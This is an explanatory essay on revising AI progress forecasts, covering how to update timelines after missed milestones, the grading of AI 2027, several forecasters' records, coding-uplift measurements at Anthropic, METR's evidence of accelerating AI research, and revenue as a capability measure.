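Suppose a forecaster predicts in January 2025 that AI will complete day-long software projects within one year, complete month-long projects within two, and automate AI research within three. The first milestone arrives six months late, in July 2026. The forecaster can delay the later dates by six months, stretch all the intervals in proportion, or keep the final date and assume progress will speed up.

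| Milestone | Original date | Delay | Stretch | Keep the final date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day-long projects | January 2026 | July 2026 | July 2026 | July 2026 |
| Month-long projects | January 2027 | July 2027 | January 2028 | April 2027 |
| Automated AI research | January 2028 | July 2028 | July 2029 | January 2028 |

Delaying later forecasts makes sense if the cause of the shortfall has gone away, as when a late delivery of chips holds up one training run but the next starts on time. Stretching them makes sense if the cause persists. AI took 18 months to make 12 months of predicted progress, which is two-thirds of the predicted pace. If that happened because companies can add chips only two-thirds as fast as they planned, AI will probably keep falling further behind the forecast.

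For the final date to hold, AI has to make the remaining 24 months of predicted progress in 18 months, which is twice its pace so far. That could happen if AI starts to speed up its own development. But a forecaster may also keep the date simply because she is reluctant to give it up.

A forecaster can't tell from one missed milestone which revision is right, although the final dates in the table already differ by up to 18 months. To choose, the forecaster has to know why AI missed the first milestone or wait for the second.

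### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to check than most scenarios because it gave figures for many intermediate steps. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared those figures with what had happened. For each numerical prediction, the project estimated the pace of progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means as fast as predicted and 0.5 means half as fast.

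| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue (one month's revenue times 12) | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | central path of the project's 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
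| Computing | continued growth | mostly on pace |
| AI's speed-up of software research | rising through 2025 | behind |

How closely the time horizon's growth matched the forecast depends on which prediction we use. AI Futures Project originally published a graph with an error, and the horizon grew at only 0.66 times the pace that graph predicted.

The overall pace was roughly 65%. The project got this figure by first combining the predictions within each category, such as revenue or computing, then combining the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. When it combined all 15 predictions directly, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. It trusted those figures less because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing, while it was most uncertain about what AI could do with a given amount of computing.

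Most of the predictions without numbers were on pace. For example, companies released agents that could book travel or order food, and the agents struggled to attract users. But the race between companies was closer than in the scenario. The project estimated that the leader was at most two months ahead, compared with three to nine months in the scenario.

### From a pace to a date

In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. January 2027 was 21 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same progress would take about 32 months, which moves the start of this period to December 2027. AI Futures Project therefore calculated that the period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This calculation uses the stretching method, which also lengthens the period from one year to about a year and a half.

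The project then chose settings for its newer model that reproduced the stretched dates. When it added slower growth in training computation and in the number of human researchers, the result was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The authors' own forecasts differed from these dates. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, slightly later than the calculated date, but he expected superintelligence only about a year later. Lifland expected full coding automation in the early 2030s and superintelligence about two years after that.

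The forecasters had already moved to later dates before they published the grading. According to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, a Croatian news report on the project's previous update, they thought fully autonomous coding would probably arrive in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), however, gives the impression that the grading made them move their forecast to between 2029 and 2032.

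*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the estimated pace had risen to 70–90% by August. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo calculated that 60% would mean early 2028. The grading led him to move his forecast forward by only one month.

The change from 65% to 70–90% is weak evidence that AI sped up, because the project had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the computing predictions for late 2025. The dropped benchmarks included SWE-bench Verified, on which AI had made only a fifth of the predicted gain. The project's biggest error in August was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, which arguably doesn't belong in an estimate of technical progress.

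### A wrong starting point can look like slow progress

The speed-up of software research had a particularly low grade, mainly because AI Futures Project now thought that AI had helped researchers much less in early 2025 than the scenario assumed. Its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the scenario. Comparing these two estimates would suggest that AI had made no progress in between, although the project believed that it had.

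The formula for the wait shows why this matters. A forecaster who overestimates the present level $L$ by a factor of $k$ should correct the wait to

$$D\log_2\left(\frac{R}{L/k}\right) = D\log_2\left(\frac{R}{L}\right) + D\log_2 k$$

where $R$ is the required level and $D$ the doubling time. The correction adds the same delay, $D\log_2 k$, to every milestone. A mistake about $D$ changes every interval in proportion.

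Suppose a forecaster thinks AI's time horizon is four hours and doubles every six months. She is right about the doubling time, but the horizon is really two hours. A year later she expects 16 hours and measures eight. Measured from her starting figure of four hours, the horizon has doubled once instead of twice, so progress seems half as fast as she predicted. She originally forecast that the horizon would reach 1,024 hours, about half a working year, four years from the start. If she doubles that time to match the apparent pace, she gets eight years, but the right answer is four and a half.

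The apparent pace also rises over time, even though AI's real rate of progress stays the same. After two years AI seems to have made three of the four expected doublings, or 75%, and after three years five of six, or 83%. The same effect could explain part of the rise in the grades for *AI 2027* between February and August.

A lower starting point can be a reason to expect faster growth. If the forecaster trusts the year-end measurement of eight hours and learns that AI began the year at two hours instead of four, she should conclude that it doubled every six months instead of every twelve. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges part of this problem. It counts the lower starting estimate as a real way in which events are behind the scenario, but accepts that "pace" is then a less natural description.

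### Greenblatt's path to Anthropic's prediction

Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant AI that is at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work independently for days or weeks. Greenblatt, in his autumn 2025 post for Redwood Research, took this to include automating AI research with virtually no human help. He gave it a 6% chance by early 2027.

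Anthropic had said little about what should happen before powerful AI arrived, so Greenblatt worked out a timeline based on the scenario in *AI 2027*. He placed powerful AI halfway between two of the scenario's milestones, in September 2027. He also judged that AI in October 2025 was about as advanced as the scenario had predicted for June 2025. The scenario took 27 months to get from that level to powerful AI, but Anthropic's prediction left only 17 months if powerful AI was to arrive in March 2027. Greenblatt therefore shortened the scenario's timeline to about 60% of its length.

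| Date | How much AI speeds up research engineers | What AI can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | tasks of about 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | day-long tasks |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | – | all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | all AI research |
| March 2027 | – | powerful AI |

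The tasks are engineering tasks inside an AI company, and Greenblatt used his factor of 0.5 to relate them to METR's horizons. This path brings powerful AI forward by six months, rather than just keeping the final date, even though AI had started late. That requires very fast growth, since going from day-long tasks in March to two-week tasks in June takes 3.3 doublings in three months. Greenblatt confirmed that the path needed doubling times of under a month in the comments on a copy of the post at LessWrong, an online forum.

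He expected a doubling about every 5.5 months. On his path, by December 2026 AI would make engineers 1.75 times as fast and could usually complete tasks nearly a day long. Anthropic's path has AI reaching roughly that level in March 2026.

Greenblatt also wrote down in advance how he would respond to different results:

- If 2026 went as he expected, he would move his dates slightly later and reduce his chance of automated AI research before 2029. He thought Anthropic's view would then be clearly wrong.
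- If AI was still on Anthropic's path in June, he would put the chance of fully automated AI research before May 2027 at about 20%, with a median of mid-2029.
- If progress fell between the two paths, he would move his dates earlier, while Anthropic should probably move its dates later.
- If progress was slower than on his own path, both should move to later dates.

Stating these responses beforehand makes it harder to explain away an awkward result. The third response shows that the same evidence can lead one forecaster to move their dates earlier and another to move them later.

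### The two paths and the events of 2026

Events fell between the two paths on most measures, but not on all of them.

| Measure | Anthropic's path | Greenblatt's own expectation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon on METR's tasks | far longer | 16 hours by December | about 40 hours in November |
| Tasks inside AI companies | many months by September | nearly a day by December | about half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October |
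| Speed-up of engineers | almost 3 times in June | 1.75 times in December | 4 times according to Anthropic's staff in April; 2 times according to Kokotajlo in August |
| Very large, easily checked programs | usually possible by October or November | later | many months of such work by spring |
| Annualised AI company revenue | – | about $100 billion by May 2027 | $100 billion at OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |

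METR's result is 1.3 doublings above the 16 hours that Greenblatt expected from the long-run trend. OpenAI's result is below his own path, although research tasks may be harder for AI than the engineering tasks he had in mind. AI wrote large, easily checked programs well ahead of even Anthropic's path. AI advanced fastest where it could test its own work, which a single number for its pace would not show.

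Anthropic's path also required AI to do all research engineering by December 2026. That seems out of reach, since OpenAI's agents still failed at much of this work in October. The prediction hasn't formally failed, because Greenblatt's deadline for judging it is July 2027.

By spring he had already raised his own probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He explained in his second post for Redwood Research that several models in a row had beaten his expectations, and that AI had done much better than he expected on large programs. He had thought progress in 2026 would be a little slower than in 2025, but now expected it to be considerably faster, partly because he foresaw a large increase in training computation.

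Greenblatt warned that his numbers weren't stable. In the week before publication, he had moved towards later dates just from thinking about the question more. He also explained why subtracting one median date from another doesn't give the expected wait between two milestones. His medians for AI surpassing human researchers as a group and for AI surpassing top experts in nearly everything were about 3.5 years apart, but he thought the wait would probably be about 1.75 years if the first came before 2035.

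This is possible because each stage has some chance of taking a very long time, and together these chances push the later median back. Greenblatt also thinks that if the first milestone comes early, the second will tend to follow more quickly. If so, a forecaster who sees the first milestone arrive late has some reason to expect a longer gap before the second.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

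In January, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who later joined METR, published predictions for 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be less than 15 hours, and a 20% chance that it would be too long for METR to measure accurately, with a true value probably above 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she raised this a little because growth might have sped up.

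By early March she thought the forecast was much too low, as she explained in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of 12 hours, and it had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours at the end of the year.

Cotra also had a theoretical reason to expect faster growth. A one-hour repair is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long project can usually be split up. An AI that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing others. She doubted this would work completely, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

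METR's November figure of about 40 hours was 0.7 doublings above her January median of 24 hours, but 1.3 doublings below her corrected forecast of 100 hours. Unless a much better result arrives in December, her original forecast will have been closer than her correction. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks during the year, but it shows how easily a forecaster can overreact to one noisy measurement.

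Her other numerical forecasts had mixed results. She predicted a top ECI score of 169, close to GPT-6 Astra's 166. Her forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualised revenue of $110 billion in December was probably too low, since OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July.

In an August post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra scored ten predictions about particular tasks. In each of five areas, she had chosen an easier task that AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by December, and a harder one with about a 20% chance.

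| Area | Easier task | Status in August | Harder task | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | match a ten-year-old at Pokémon | done | match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | not done |
| Logistics | organise a child's party | unclear | organise a wedding for 100 guests | not done |
| Video | make a coherent four-minute film | close | make a festival-quality short film | not done |
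| Game design | make a simple two-hour game | probably done | make an excellent ten-hour game | not done |
| Mathematics | solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | done | write a paper fit for a top journal | doubtful |

AI had proved enough new results to supply the mathematics for the paper, but several people told Cotra that it couldn't yet explain them well enough to write it. She concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

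The scores alone don't establish this. Her probabilities implied that AI would manage about four easier tasks and one harder one by the end of December. By mid-August it had managed about three of the easier tasks and perhaps one of the harder ones. Mathematics was clearly ahead of her forecast, but whether the other areas were ahead depends on how she expected progress to be spread through the year. She also noted that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

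### The 2025 forecasting survey

Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. She made them in a survey of 421 people, whose results Epoch AI analysed. Most respondents had some experience of AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Level when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
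|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were reasonably good except on Cybench. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so the survey gives no reason to trust either group more about the next year.

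The revenue forecast was by far the furthest off, proportionally, of those in the table. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of including the outcome, and only 58% of the revenue ranges did. The error was partly due to another wrong starting level. The survey's $4.7 billion used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and by December the real total was about $6.4 billion.

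The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's starting figure. If respondents had applied the same growth to $6.4 billion, they would have predicted about $22 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was actually 4.8-fold. The outcome was 1.9 times the forecast, with a factor of about 1.36 from the starting level and 1.4 from growth, so the old figure explains nearly half of the error in proportional terms. Epoch AI attributes more of the error to growth, because many respondents explained that they expected revenue only to double or triple.

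FrontierMath offers a small test of how well people revise their forecasts. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were typically about 30% too low, and those made after it were about 10% too high. The news made the forecasts more accurate, although people slightly overreacted to it.

### Todd's scores for 18 months of forecasts

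In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts by several groups with what had happened by October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd thinks that anyone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

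Todd's own errors were also mostly underestimates. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before that.

He did better on METR's 80% horizon. Most forecasters expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but AI reached that in April. His forecast of six hours still looked about right in October. His revenue forecast may turn out too high. He predicted that the leading companies would have $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, whereas superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion, which they had passed by July.

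AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026.

Todd traces many of his errors to a choice he made in early 2025. AI progress had sped up the year before, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. He also correctly expected few large effects on employment or economic output by now. Better predictions of what AI can do wouldn't necessarily have led to better predictions about the economy.

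### Whether lower expectations were more accurate

Forecasters who lowered their expectations in 2025 were right about one important measure, the 80% time horizon. The central path of AI Futures Project's original model put it at about three working weeks by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's is probably around eight hours, nearly four doublings less. The horizon had been on pace in February, but the model assumed that growth would accelerate sharply later in the year, so the early match was poor evidence that the rest of the path was right.

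In 2025, AI fell behind *AI 2027*'s forecast for software repairs, but delaying every prediction to match would have made the revenue forecast less accurate. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026 and $55 billion a year by the end of 2026. According to Todd, Anthropic was already earning about $65 billion a year that September.

Revising each measure separately would have been better. At the start of 2026, SWE-bench Verified, valuations and the estimated speed-up of research were all behind the *AI 2027* forecasts, but revenue was slightly ahead, and forecasters already knew they had underestimated it. The overall figure of 65% combined all of these. It also included the lower starting estimate for the speed-up of research, which should have pushed the later dates back by a fixed amount.

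The forecast dates for automated AI research are harder to judge because none has arrived. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) reversed much of the earlier lengthening of timelines. It used METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, and METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, AI's contribution to its own progress was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

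They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make human researchers unnecessary, by the end of 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

If the new dates are right, the forecasts of late 2025 moved several years in the wrong direction. But those dates depend heavily on one estimate for one company, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At the lower end, AI's contribution would be much smaller and the case for 2027 much weaker.

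## What coding speed-up and revenue imply for automated research

AI Futures Project had started looking for alternatives to time horizons months before METR reported on Anthropic. In an April 2026 discussion, the project said a solid trend in coding uplift would be significantly better than METR's time-horizon trend, and that revenue might work too. By August it was using time horizons, coding uplift and revenue together, partly because forecasters disagreed so much about the time horizon an Automated Coder would need and about how fast doubling times were shrinking.

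There is much less disagreement about the uplift an Automated Coder would provide. Kokotajlo puts it at 20x, and the project's full model at about 32x. The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 leaves only the gain from AI, so an uplift that rises from 1.25x to 1.5x, then to 2x and 3x, has doubled its gain three times. The wait is

$$T = D\log_2\left(\frac{U_{\text{required}}-1}{U_{\text{present}}-1}\right)$$

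where $D$ is the doubling time of uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's August values were a present uplift of 2x, a required uplift of 20x and a doubling time of five months. The gain has to grow 19-fold, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That gives May 2028. Requiring 32x instead would add less than four months.

AI Futures Project explains that in the full model, the gain doubles faster as AI approaches the point where it can do every coding task, including the ones people still do better. With Kokotajlo's settings, the uplift method gave a median of October 2027 for the Automated Coder, according to figures a reader copied from the project's website. It gave a 10% chance of a date before November 2026 and a 10% chance of one after May 2031.

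A reader of AI Futures Project's blog objected that no speed-up, however large, shows that AI can work without programmers, because any multiple of zero programmers is still zero. The reply was that AI is gradually taking over more of the coding, so the speed-up shows how close it is to doing all of it. The reader wasn't fully persuaded, and suggested that the best programmers might get far beyond 32x before any manager could do without them. That seems possible, but it would change this forecast less than a similar doubt changes a time-horizon forecast, because raising the required speed-up from 20x to 100x adds 2.4 doublings, or a year.

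### Lower estimates of uplift can bring the date forward

A forecaster who lowers the present uplift from 2x to 1.5x but keeps the same doubling time has to add one doubling. With Kokotajlo's values, the wait rises from 21 months to 26.

Lowering an estimate of past uplift has the opposite effect, because uplift must then have grown faster to reach its present level. In the following illustrative figures, a forecaster calculates the doubling time from two estimates made 16 months apart and requires an uplift of 20x.

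| Uplift 16 months ago | Uplift now | Doubling time | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 2x | 8.0 months | 34 months |
| 1.1x | 2x | 4.8 months | 20 months |
| 1.25x | 1.5x | 16.0 months | 84 months |
| 1.1x | 1.5x | 6.9 months | 36 months |

If AI was less useful in the past than the forecaster thought, the wait falls from 34 months to 20. If AI is less useful now than the forecaster thought, the wait rises to 84 months, because there is further to go and progress has been slower. If the forecaster overestimated both, the effects nearly cancel.

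Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, noted that in AI Futures Project's grading of *AI 2027*, uplift had made only 17% of the progress the scenario predicted. Part of that shortfall arose because the project had lowered its estimate of uplift at the start. That correction also makes the trend since early 2025 steeper, so someone who extended the trend would expect automated research sooner.

All of this requires good measurements of uplift, and there are very few.

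### Timing developers with and without AI

METR ran the best-designed study, which is also one of the oldest, in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source projects they had known for five years on average. They supplied 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would save nearly 40% of the time. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the study's abstract.

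Taking 19% longer is an uplift of 0.84x in the uplift formula. The gain is therefore negative, and a negative number has no real logarithm, so the formula gives no date.

METR ran another study later in 2025. METR (2026) reported that programmers from the original group took 18% less time with AI, an uplift of about 1.2x. The interval ran from 38% less time to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, an uplift of about 1.04x, and their interval also included no speed-up.

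METR doesn't trust these results much, because many of the people and tasks that gain most from AI never entered the study. A programmer who relies on AI has good reason to refuse to work without it. Suppose AI speeds up half of all programmers by 1.1x and they take part, while it speeds up the other half by 3x and they stay away. The study would measure 1.1x however many tasks it included. METR concluded that AI probably did speed up programmers by late 2025, but couldn't determine by how much.

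Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound. Starting from 1.04x, the formula gives a wait of 44 months instead of 21. Starting from 1.2x, it gives 33 months. The two uplifts would feel almost the same to a programmer, but the gain is five times as large at 1.2x. The method is therefore sensitive to small errors when uplift is low. This weakness gradually disappears as uplift rises, and at 4x an error of 0.16 hardly matters.

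The programmers in METR's studies also differ from the staff of AI companies. They knew their projects extremely well, so there was less for AI to tell them, and they could use only publicly available models. AI companies can use better models before releasing them, and can spend far more on running them.

### What Anthropic's staff report

The main evidence from inside a company is a series of staff surveys at Anthropic. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x over seven months, ending in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. The gain above 1x therefore grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was well above the long-run trend in ability, so Kokotajlo recalculated the doubling time as if a model that good had arrived on trend, and got 3.5 months. He settled on five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought uplift was growing more slowly.

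Staff probably overstate how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's first study, programmers overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. In an article on its own survey, METR (2026) says that surveys have tended to find larger gains than experiments, but it still considers them useful because they are cheap and can reach people inside AI companies. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions, and concluded that the answers were little evidence about the level of risk.

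Exaggeration makes the trend wrong only if it changes over time. If people always report four times the true gain, the real uplift rose from 1.06x to 1.75x, and the gain still grew 12-fold. The forecaster would have the right doubling time but would need to add two doubling times to the predicted wait.

It may well have increased, because better models lead people to do more work of little value. Suppose a researcher asks an AI to build an elaborate display of her project's unfinished tasks. It takes one hour instead of ten, so she may report being ten times as fast, but she would never have built it without AI. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt suggests a better question: how much faster would all the staff have to work, in meetings and in thought as well as in coding, for the company to do equally well without AI?

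Greenblatt estimated the uplift from Mythos Preview at about 1.55x, or 1.75x for engineering alone. If 1.25x was right seven months earlier, an engineering uplift of 1.75x implies that the gain over 1x doubled every 4.4 months. His earlier estimates imply a similar doubling time of about five months. In *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before the Mythos announcement, he put the engineering speed-up at OpenAI and Anthropic at 1.4x at the start of 2026 and 1.6x by the time of writing. These are one person's judgements, but he distinguished carefully between different meanings of uplift, while Anthropic published almost nothing about how it had worded its question.

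He was unhappy about this because the answer matters so much. If he believed staff were four times as fast, he would expect the Automated Coder in about 1.3 years instead of four. Most of that change would come from thinking AI was already further along, rather than from expecting faster progress.

The surveys also covered different people, and a trend that mixes heavy users with ordinary staff can rise or fall without any change in AI. According to a thread quoted by the forum user wunan, Anthropic's November 2025 survey for Claude Opus 4.5 asked heavy users, whose median answer was 2x and mean was over 3x. The thread's author suspected that these numbers were inflated.

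By October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model were reporting an average speed-up of about 12x, twice what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In Kokotajlo's formula, 12x would put the Automated Coder four months away. METR gave the answers very little weight. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that they came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort, and that speeding up individuals isn't the same as speeding up the company. Staff also told METR that AI still mostly assisted researchers and did little research entirely by itself.

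### From faster coding to faster research

Even a correct figure for coding uplift would overstate how much faster AI is improving. Suppose a researcher needs two days to write the code for an experiment, which then runs for three days on the company's chips. If AI makes her four times as fast at coding, the whole experiment takes three and a half days instead of five, so she gets results only 1.4 times as fast. She could run several experiments at once, but only if the company had enough chips.

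Researchers also spend time choosing experiments and interpreting results. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much this matters at Anthropic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) began with a standard economic formula in which a researcher's output depends on both code and other work:

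$$Y = q_c^{\,\beta}\, q_o^{\,1-\beta}$$

Here $q_c$ is the amount of code, $q_o$ is the amount of other work, and $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If $\beta$ is one half and the amount of code grows eightfold while the other work doesn't change, output rises by a factor of $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8.

This formula assumes a certain degree to which extra code can substitute for other work. Kwa found that the gain in output stayed between 2.75x and 2.9x across a wide range of assumptions about this. If extra code is nearly useless without extra ideas, researchers will move their time from coding to thinking. Getting eight times the code from less coding time means AI must have made coding more than eight times as fast, which frees a lot of time for ideas. If code is a good substitute for other work, researchers will spend most of their time coding, so AI must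 have made coding less than eight times as fast.

The quality of the code matters more. Programmers in METR's first study wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold increase is really 4.4-fold. Kwa also allowed for AI helping more with unimportant code than with important code. With both corrections, researchers' output rises by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1. His central estimate was about 2.5x, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. One reader of Kwa's analysis said his own team could now test ideas much faster but found good ones about as often as before, which is a reason for a lower estimate.

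Greenblatt has a formula for the remaining steps. He assumes that the speed of AI research depends on both labour and the chips available for experiments, with an exponent of 0.55 on labour. He also attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research and one-third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up. If researchers become $U$ times as fast and the supply of chips stays the same, AI progress becomes faster by a factor of

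$$P = \tfrac{2}{3}\,U^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The table combines this with Kwa's simplest formula.

| | 8 times the code | 20 times the code | Researchers 4 times as fast at everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' output | 2.8x | 4.5x | 4.0x |
| AI research | 1.8x | 2.3x | 2.1x |
| AI progress | 1.5x | 1.9x | 1.8x |

Kokotajlo expects roughly 20 times as much code from an Automated Coder, but even that wouldn't quite double the pace of AI progress if AI helped only with coding. For progress to go much faster, AI would also have to help choose and interpret experiments, or companies would need many more chips. Kwa estimates that their computing power triples every year. If it grew eightfold in two years while researchers became 3.5 times as fast, AI research would receive about five times as much effective effort. Some of that growth is needed to keep progress steady, though, because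 improvements get harder to find.

Greenblatt considers any exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, so researchers four times as fast could speed up AI progress by anywhere from 1.3x to 2.1x. With his preferred value, AI progress doubles when researchers become 5.3 times as fast. He thinks AI Futures Project's model would require them to be about eight times as fast. In April, Anthropic thought that doubling progress would require an uplift about ten times as large as the one it had observed, or roughly 40x as measured by the staff survey.

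### Working backwards from METR's report

The Anthropic staff's estimate of 12x looks much too high, because METR's investigation found that the pace of progress had only roughly doubled. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the ECI, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the speed-up.

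We can therefore run Greenblatt's formula backwards to estimate uplift without relying on people's own reports of their productivity. METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. If the speed of progress has doubled, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast, which requires researchers to be about 4.2 times as fast. We calculated the dates below with Kokotajlo's formula, using 4.2 as the present uplift and starting from late October 2026.

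| Speed of progress compared with the past | Implied speed-up of researchers | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (low end of METR's range) | 1.7x | autumn 2028 |
| 2x (METR's main estimate) | 4.2x | late 2027 |
| 3x (high end of METR's range) | 9x | spring 2027 |

These dates are very rough. Changing the exponent to 0.7 or 0.3 moves the 4.2x in the middle row to 3x or 14x. Coding uplift is also probably higher than the overall speed-up of research labour, which would bring the dates forward. Still, the middle row is close to the 4x that Greenblatt thought very unlikely in April, though by October the staff had much better models.

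METR says progress might not really have doubled, because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. If Anthropic's staff can't measure this precisely with all the data available, an outside forecaster should use a wide range.

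### Revenue as a measure of capability

Revenue is much easier to measure than uplift, and it depends on customers, who have to pay for what they think AI is worth. AI Futures Project found that the leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI. If the ECI rises by $g$ points a year, the fit implies that revenue grows each year by a factor of

$$10^{g/15}$$

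The ECI has been rising by about 15 points a year, which gives tenfold annual revenue growth. If it slowed to 10 points a year, revenue would grow only about 4.6-fold. Over two years, a company would grow 22-fold instead of 100-fold, so even a modest slowdown in capability growth greatly lowers a revenue forecast.

Correcting a past ECI score has a different effect. Suppose the score rose from 145 to 160 in a year while revenue grew tenfold, and it then turns out that the earlier score should have been 140. AI gained 20 points that year rather than 15, so the fit becomes tenfold revenue growth per 20 points. If the forecaster also expects the ECI to keep rising by 20 points a year, her revenue forecast doesn't change. But if she corrects the fit and still expects 15 points a year, she will predict 5.6-fold growth instead of tenfold. A lower estimate of early capability can therefore bring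 forward a forecast of automated research without changing a revenue forecast.

The fit can't be extended very far. If the ECI rose twice as fast, at 30 points a year, revenue would grow 100-fold, and Anthropic's $65 billion in September 2026 would become $6.5 trillion a year later, which nobody expects. Also, some of the recent acceleration is in models that Anthropic hasn't released, and these earn nothing from customers until they are released. AI Futures Project uses a median of five- to sevenfold growth a year at present, even though Anthropic has been growing tenfold, because it expects Anthropic to slow down soon.

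Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Later figures are consistent with the 2026 rate. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had about $30 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone had $100 billion by July 2026, which is growth of nearly eightfold a year.

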